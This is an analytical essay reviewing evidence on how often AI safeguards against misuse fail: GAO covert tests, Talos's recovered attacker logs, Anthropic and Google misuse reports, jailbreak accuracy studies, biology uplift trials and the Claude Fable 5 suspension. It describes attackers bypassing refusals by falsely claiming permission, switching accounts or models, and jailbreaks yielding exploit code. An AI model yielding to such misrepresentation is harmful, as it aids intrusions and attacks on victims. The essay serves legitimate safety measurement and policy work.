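Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. OpenAI could review ChatGPT's responses, and ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. SpaceXAI, quoted by Mascaro, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each new model. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

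SpaceXAI's letter said that the output GAO tested came from paid accounts in the United States, for which the company has separate moderation policies. Brinsa cites a report by FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, that SpaceXAI considers these accounts a lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is partly reasonable, since a payment can help identify a customer. But anyone can buy a subscription, so an attacker may get looser moderation by paying for a month's access.

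More broadly, Brinsa criticizes these safeguards for trying to judge a user's intent from context that the user supplies. Anthropic says it designs its protections "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and uses several layers. But if every layer relies on the user's apparent purpose, a user who misrepresents that purpose can defeat them all at once, which is another example of correlated failure. A filter that blocks certain information regardless of the reason given would avoid this, but it would also block every engineer and researcher who legitimately needs that information. That is easier to justify for nerve agents than for electrical substations.

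### The Senate and the missing retest

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the study and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. She has announced that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. In her statement, she called a major attack planned with AI "a question of when — not if" unless Congress acts. GAO's tests don't support a forecast that firm, because they don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many attempts would succeed.

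Neither GAO nor the companies appear to have published a retest, so the companies' statements that their safeguards have improved remain unchecked for what GAO tested. MeriTalk reports that GAO has accepted a separate request from Representative Pfluger to review terrorists' use of AI and how federal agencies work with technology companies to counter it. That review, which was still waiting for staff, covers government efforts and is not a new undercover test.

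A repeat of the spring tests could be small. GAO could keep the same stopping rule, try both scenarios on every platform and use two or three teams that don't share notes. It could also let some tests continue after the first success to find out how long an account stays active.

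## What attackers' own records show

GAO's investigators only posed as attackers, but real attackers sometimes leave their records where others can find them. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of such records. They show people doing real damage with help from AI models, and very few of these people needed any special skill to get that help. Neither these records nor the misuse reports that AI companies publish show how often safeguards fail.

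### The logs that Talos collected

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected many of these logs, along with instruction files, finished software and the output of some attacks. It doesn't say how many it has or how it obtained them.

Some of the users were writing malicious software. Others were running scams and thefts on a larger scale, and many were looking for security flaws, either to report for a reward or to exploit. Their skill ranged from almost none to expert.

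Several attackers had already done harm. One operator collected passwords and access keys, and the recovered files contain output from 54 targets. A Spanish-speaking attacker copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users from an app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

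Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Attackers could often get help with a simple claim that they had permission, and Talos saw no sophisticated evasion. It found the same weakness across models and platforms.

AISI's specialists need hours to break some systems, but they look for universal jailbreaks, while Talos's attackers needed help with one job. Much of that job looked like ordinary security work, which developers don't want their models to refuse.

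Refusals do appear in the logs. One model repeatedly resisted helping a novice build a tool to knock websites offline, but only after it had supplied a basic working version. The Telegram attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one. In another case, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website but helped the same person with password attacks in other conversations. Those attacks made about 1.9 million guesses without a successful login. The safeguards in these cases were present but inconsistent. Talos says that most actors got models to comply but gives no counts, so the share could be 55% or 95%.

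Some of the cases provide little evidence about safeguards. Talos recovered instructions and output from the operator who collected passwords, but no conversation, so nobody can tell what, if anything, the model refused. Talos also describes a network of up to 582 hijacked cryptocurrency miners, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining software.

The model was sometimes right to comply. One user with more than 40 catalogued findings appears to have been a legitimate researcher working within a company's reward programme. Talos acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether someone had a client's permission or had invented the client.

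A log on the attacker's computer also leaves out most of what the provider does. It doesn't record what monitoring systems flagged. If the provider bans the account, the log may stop, just as it would if the user lost interest.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation as seen from the provider's side. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

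Refusal training didn't stop the group, because its members misled Claude about who they were. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which suggests that monitoring over time caught the group, rather than a block on any single request. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

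The group had by then broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, it had Claude search internal databases and pick out proprietary information. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to the breached systems to other teams. If so, banning the accounts cut off the group's access to Claude but did not end the intrusions.

The monitoring's effectiveness is hard to judge because Anthropic gives no start date for the operation. It says only that the attackers avoided notice for long enough to launch their campaign. The published account is consistent with a detection delay of two days, which would be fairly good for a safeguard of this kind, or two months, which would be poor. Anthropic also doesn't say how many requests Claude refused. At its peak, the group was making several requests a second, so it could have continued despite many refusals.

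After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

### A year of banned accounts

Any single campaign may be unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find the accounts, but the study doesn't give the number found by each.

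The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and these accounts tended to be among the most dangerous.

Each account also has a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to it.

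The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 in the first half of the year to 1.28 in the second, and some of that rise is probably real. Better detection could in principle explain all of it, but Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk attackers relative to low-risk ones, which would be a large improvement in six months.

The study is less informative about harm. Because the score is a sum, an account can score fairly high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues also warn that scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude at length compared with people who gave up after a few refusals.

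Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about damage. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. After these thefts, Anthropic banned accounts and shared what it knew with authorities and victims.

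Some of the attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. The number of attackers is also uncertain in such cases, because several people may share one customer's key or one person may use many keys.

Only one case in the report involved the better-protected Fable and Mythos models, and it was distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The stronger safeguards may well explain why there were no other cases, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models, because Anthropic released Fable partway through the period and restricted access to Mythos. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from the report.

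### Google's reports on Gemini

In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group reviewed how government-backed hacking groups had used Gemini. It found that the groups worked faster with Gemini but had not gained new abilities, and that attempts to use publicly available jailbreaks had failed. A follow-up in November 2025 described an actor who, after a refusal, misrepresented the purpose of the request and then got help. Google said it had disabled the accounts involved.

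These reports improve on Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign by mentioning failed attempts as well as successful ones. However, analysts who start from known groups will miss attackers nobody has identified, and the reports describe a few failures without counting how many there were.

### Boko Haram's use of AI

The evidence that Boko Haram used AI came from interviews, not from any provider's safeguards. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes speaking to former members of the Nigerian jihadist group in summer 2025 and early 2026. Her study for the University of Cambridge, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 people. The study indicates that the group used AI throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026).

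HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises findings that both of the group's main factions used AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Each faction set up a special unit to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadist contacts trained selected members and helped with accounts and subscriptions.

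The models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but former members described these refusals as manageable. Trained users got around some of them, asked their outside trainers for help with others, and switched accounts if a provider blocked one.

The reported harm is more serious than in most of the other cases. Former members said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives and carry out better-coordinated attacks with fewer fighters. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. She also doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

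Interviews can also be unreliable, because people may misremember events from a year or two earlier or have reasons to exaggerate. Ordinary fighters generally weren't allowed to use the tools, so some of what they know may be second-hand. But interviews can reveal what happened after a refusal or a ban, which providers rarely learn. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a delay, which seems about right for this group. A provider might have recorded three banned accounts when all three belonged to one unit that kept working.

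### The missing fraction

To say how often real attackers get past a safeguard, one would need to calculate

bypass rate = (C + U) / (C + U + F)

Here C is the number of harmful attempts that succeeded and that the provider later caught, U is the number that succeeded without the provider noticing, and F is the number that failed. The published sources supply pieces of each:

| Part of the fraction | What the sources supply | What is missing |
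|---|---|---|
| C: successes that the provider caught | Anthropic's espionage campaign, and an unknown share of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied | The number of successful attempts per account |
| U: successes that the provider did not notice | Possibly some of the cases described by Talos and by Juelich | Any estimate of the total, and whether providers had in fact noticed these cases |
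| F: failed attempts | Scattered examples from Talos, Juelich and Google | Counts |

Published cases do little to narrow down the bypass rate, the share of all attempts that succeed. Suppose a provider reports 800 attempts that succeeded before it caught them. If another 200 succeeded unnoticed and 99,000 failed, the bypass rate is 1%. If 7,200 succeeded unnoticed and only 2,000 failed, the rate is 80%.

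Talos's logs have a different bias because they come from people who left their files exposed, which careful attackers are less likely to do. The absence of sophisticated evasion in the logs is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely use it. But if careless people could get help this easily, more careful ones presumably could too.

The logs probably also overrepresent successful attackers. Someone who gives up after one refused session leaves one log, while someone who gets useful help may leave dozens. Suppose 90 out of 100 would-be attackers quit after one session and the other ten continue for 50 sessions each. Those ten would leave 500 of the 590 logs, or about 85%. A random sample of logs would mostly show attackers the safeguards had failed to stop, even though the safeguards had stopped nine in ten.

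People who never try because they expect a refusal or a ban leave no logs, and the bypass rate doesn't count them. But they may account for much of the harm that safeguards prevent. A safeguard that deters all the casual attackers could even have a higher bypass rate afterwards, because only determined attackers would remain.

Many requests are also hard to classify. A request to scan a company's website for weaknesses might come from a thief or from a consultant the company hired. Anthropic says that tasks in the espionage campaign looked legitimate in isolation. Counting every such request as an attack would make the safeguards look far too weak, but counting none would leave out much of the campaign. A provider can often judge a request only afterwards, by looking at all of the account's activity.

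The unit also matters, because the success rate per request can be far lower than the rate per project, as it was for ChatGPT in GAO's covert tests. GAO could report four successes out of four because its tests had a clear unit and a known number of attempts, but investigators made those attempts rather than real attackers.

### Data that would fill the gap

The most useful addition to misuse reports would be a short record for each banned account:

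- the number of harmful requests that the model refused or a classifier blocked
- the number of harmful requests that succeeded after the first refusal
- the time between the first harmful request and the ban
- the safeguard or outside tip that first raised the alarm
- whether the same person had used an account that the provider had already banned
- any harm that the provider knows occurred before the ban.

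Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that run hosted models could compile most of this data. They could publish quarterly totals for each type of misuse, which would tell attackers little about how any safeguard works. An outside body such as AISI could check a sample of accounts against a common definition of success, since companies might otherwise choose definitions that make them look good.

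The totals could mislead. A provider that banned people after a single refusal would report very few later successes, but it would also ban many innocent users, so it should publish the number of bans it reversed on appeal. The totals would also cover only attackers who were caught. Repeated refusals help a provider notice an account, so banned accounts may have had more failed attempts than the accounts it missed, which would make their bypass rate lower than the true rate.

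The number of successful attacks that nobody noticed is harder to estimate. Reviewing random conversations would be inefficient because misuse is so rare, and many users would object to the loss of privacy.

Ecologists have a cheaper method for counting animals they can't see. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. For misuse, the two catches would be two separate lists of malicious accounts. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ accounts and m appear on both, the estimated total is

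N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a provider's own systems find 800 malicious accounts in a year. Outside sources independently identify 50, and 20 of those are already on the provider's list. The estimated total is 800 × 50 / 20 = 2,000, which would mean the provider caught about 40%. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless attackers are probably easier for everyone to find, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

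Providers already have some of what they need for this calculation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of cases. Anthropic could count the accounts that outsiders pointed out and report how many it had already banned. Talos's logs could provide another outside list, if Talos shared them and providers could match the recovered conversations to accounts. Even if only a few dozen accounts matched, providers could report how many they had banned before Talos found the logs and how long each ban had taken.

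## What an attacker gains once a safeguard fails

An attacker gains something only if the model answers, the answer is correct and complete enough to use, and a person can act on it. Even a complete count of bypasses would therefore not show how much harm attackers could do with the answers. Most tests of safeguards check only whether the model answers. AISI's stricter standard also covers accuracy, and GAO's investigators went further by checking places and purchases in person.

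### Accuracy after a jailbreak

It is hard to check whether a jailbroken answer is right. Few people can judge instructions for a weapon, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems, and made Llama models refuse them, either through instructions or through further training. They then jailbroke the models and calculated

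loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered count, so the loss measures wrong answers rather than refusals.

The researchers couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded maths problems to mention weapons or crime until the model refused. Odd wording might itself cause mistakes, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form.

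The worst of the eight kinds of jailbreak cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, so a 92% loss would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. A jailbreak's success rate was also a poor guide to the accuracy of its answers. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

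An attack success rate can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker gets. But the average loss in answer quality shouldn't reassure developers much, because attackers can choose the jailbreaks that reduce it least.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

In the 2025 study, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as one with eight billion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, on five biology benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for whatever worked best.

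The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 |

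On average, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy, while jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Two thirds of Opus's loss came from a benchmark on planning DNA cloning, where its accuracy dropped from 97% to 73%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about five percentage points or less. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 was still more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

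The two studies may disagree because they used different jailbreaks or because they tested different model families. The earlier one compared different sizes of Llama from a single generation. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and only harmless questions, so their trend may not hold for other models or harmful questions.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss is less relevant to a protected model. The automated attack that AISI published in February 2026 got past those classifiers and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' safety cases should not count on jailbroken models being less capable. That seems right, at least for single questions.

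Long tasks may be different. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% when it worked as a research agent on biology tasks. The researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks for agents, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

Small losses in accuracy can also compound over many steps. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right 35% of the time. A 7.7% loss lowers the accuracy of each step to 83% and that of the whole plan to 16%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A trained biologist would catch some errors that a beginner might miss.

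### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could use a model's help to get laboratory results. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the trial the largest and longest of its kind held in person.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right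 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval or p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
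| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result compares four successes in one group with five in the other, so it is weak evidence either way. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

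Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis also suggests that AI helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did it after seeing how few people had finished.

Specialists had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters predicted 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

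They had some reason for optimism, since METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the novices often couldn't get that expertise out of the models or recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

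The models ran without safety classifiers, so safeguards don't explain the modest effect. Switching off classifiers does not undo refusal training, but ordinary laboratory tasks probably gave the models little reason to refuse. The trial therefore comes closer to measuring what novices gain after a bypass than how well safeguards work. It also omitted hard parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting the steps into one continuous process.

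### Stronger models and trained users

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The strongest models in their trial date from August 2025, and a group that trained its members for months would probably use even those models better than novices did.

Uplift is already much clearer for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, though the models alone often did better than the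 novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

The models in this study had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, since participants may not have mentioned every obstacle, but it gives little reason to think the safeguards held them back.

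Trials with trained biologists have used newer models. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But none of the protocols would have worked, since even the best had two critical failures.

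These groups are small. People using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, although they could spread the same 16 hours of work over four days instead of three. The trial also produced only a written protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

A defensive exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a better idea of what skilled users can do. Anthropic describes five teams that designed ways to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone experienced in using AI models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible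 without the model, but no team tried it without AI.

The specialists still did better because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Across its tests, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. More capable users may therefore gain more from the same jailbreak, even though they need less help. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. No laboratory trial has tested that judgement.

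One of the people who ran the novice trial recommends repeating such trials about every six months and piloting designs for trials with experts now. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate real effects.

### The same bypass rate, different risks

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a harmful project and half of them get past a model's safeguards. If q₀ is the chance of finishing the project without the model and q₁ the chance with it, the model adds

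100 × 0.5 × (q₁ − q₀)

successful projects a year. The figures below are invented.

| Project | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, slight help | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Difficult, substantial help | 1% | 4% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Easier, slight help | 20% | 28% | 1.4 | 4 |

The bypass rate is the same in every row, but the number of added successes varies by a factor of 20. The ratio that uplift trials usually report doesn't determine that number either, because a ratio of 1.4 means one added success every five years in the first row and four a year in the last. A developer also needs to know how often people succeed without help and how much damage a success would do, since a rare success with a biological weapon could easily do more damage than many successful frauds.

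Better safeguards would prevent the most successes in the last row of the table, where halving the bypass rate prevents two a year, compared with one every ten years in the first row.

### Web search, a weaker model or an expert

All of these calculations depend on what "without the model" means. Most trials give the comparison group internet access. In an account of its planning trials, Anthropic argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift more broadly, as what a model adds to other publicly available research or tools.

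Small changes to the comparison can greatly affect the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the published paper describing the central method. The AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, so the AI group's usual advantage disappeared. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result, but it suggests that part of AI's help is finding the right document.

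Web search is a sensible comparison for estimating what AI as a whole has added. It is less suitable for judging one model's safeguards, because an attacker can try another model if the first one refuses. If the project in the second row of the table had a 3% chance of success with a weaker model that anyone can use, the better model would add 0.5 successes a year instead of 1.5.

Comparing each model only with the one before would miss the gradual build-up of risk that Tse and colleagues warn about. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview avoids this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. A developer could report both comparisons, using the one with 2023 tools to show the total change and the one with the previous model to show what its own safeguards can still prevent.

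Help from an expert is a much higher standard. Anthropic's graders use a scale that runs from a web search, through a junior specialist, to a world-leading expert, and none had placed a model at the top by the time of the Mythos 5.1 tests. A model well short of that level can still be dangerous, since most attackers could never recruit such an expert. An expert might also refuse, ask what the work is for or call the police, while a jailbroken model running on an attacker's own computer would do none of these things unless someone had built it to.

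## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June and switched it off for every customer three days later, after Amazon researchers reported getting it to do some security work it should have declined. The model returned on 1 July with an additional classifier.

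### From release to return

Fable 5 was the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. In the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

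On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

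On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### A margin of blocked harmless requests

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a client's systems to test them. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign uses include debugging and installing security patches.

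The safety margin is the set of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers are designed to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier blocks everything above 2, it misses 2.3% of harmful requests and blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. Adding a margin by lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the misses to 0.13%, but the classifier then blocks 16% of harmless requests.

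A wide margin makes serious bypasses rarer but trivial ones easier to find. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 1.5, 31% of harmful requests get through with the threshold at 2, but only 7% with the threshold at 1. At the threshold of 1, the same jailbreak also releases 96% of the harmless requests that the classifier had been blocking. Someone who tested only those requests would conclude that the jailbreak nearly always works, even though the classifier would still stop 93% of the harmful ones.

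Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests in the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In the example, a small drop in the score lets through only requests near the threshold. A large drop for one type of request can unlock one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak has to cause large drops across many types.

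Real classifiers don't measure danger on a single scale, and Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5's margin. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy hurts its relations with customers.

### What Amazon's report showed

Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, in the minor category. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

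By 30 June Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the output in the report offered little to an attacker who could use another model. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a task that weaker models can also do doesn't show whether the technique exposed abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. To find that out, someone would need to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe a test of this kind.

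The exploit code is also hard to count as part of the safety margin. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. It makes an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for writing exploits that other models can write. Anthropic published this detailed list only after Fable 5 had returned, so outsiders could not use it to judge the bypass in June.

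Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. She says the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. The planted flaws make the test somewhat more demanding because, unlike the known vulnerabilities, they could not have been in the model's training data.

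Moussouris called the government's response hasty and misguided. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the jailbreak easy, but in her own post she denies that it was a bypass, because she considers the work in question an essential part of defence. This is partly a disagreement about what Fable 5 should decline. The model did something its developer had meant it to decline, even if the developer should have allowed it.

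About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what Amazon found.

### The government's case

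Officials described a much more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. This contradicts the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris. It also goes beyond Axios' report, which says the other companies called officials but not that those companies had found a bypass themselves.

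The two sides also disagree about the negotiations. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei argued that the jailbreak didn't need an urgent fix and officials took this as a refusal.

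A senior White House official also said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site whose article draws on Politico. This might mean only that the agency got the same output, which would not show whether the output was dangerous.

Another reported concern was that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* says it was unclear how the White House had learned of the access or which organisation was involved. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised the matter with the company. If the suspicion was correct, it would help explain the urgency.

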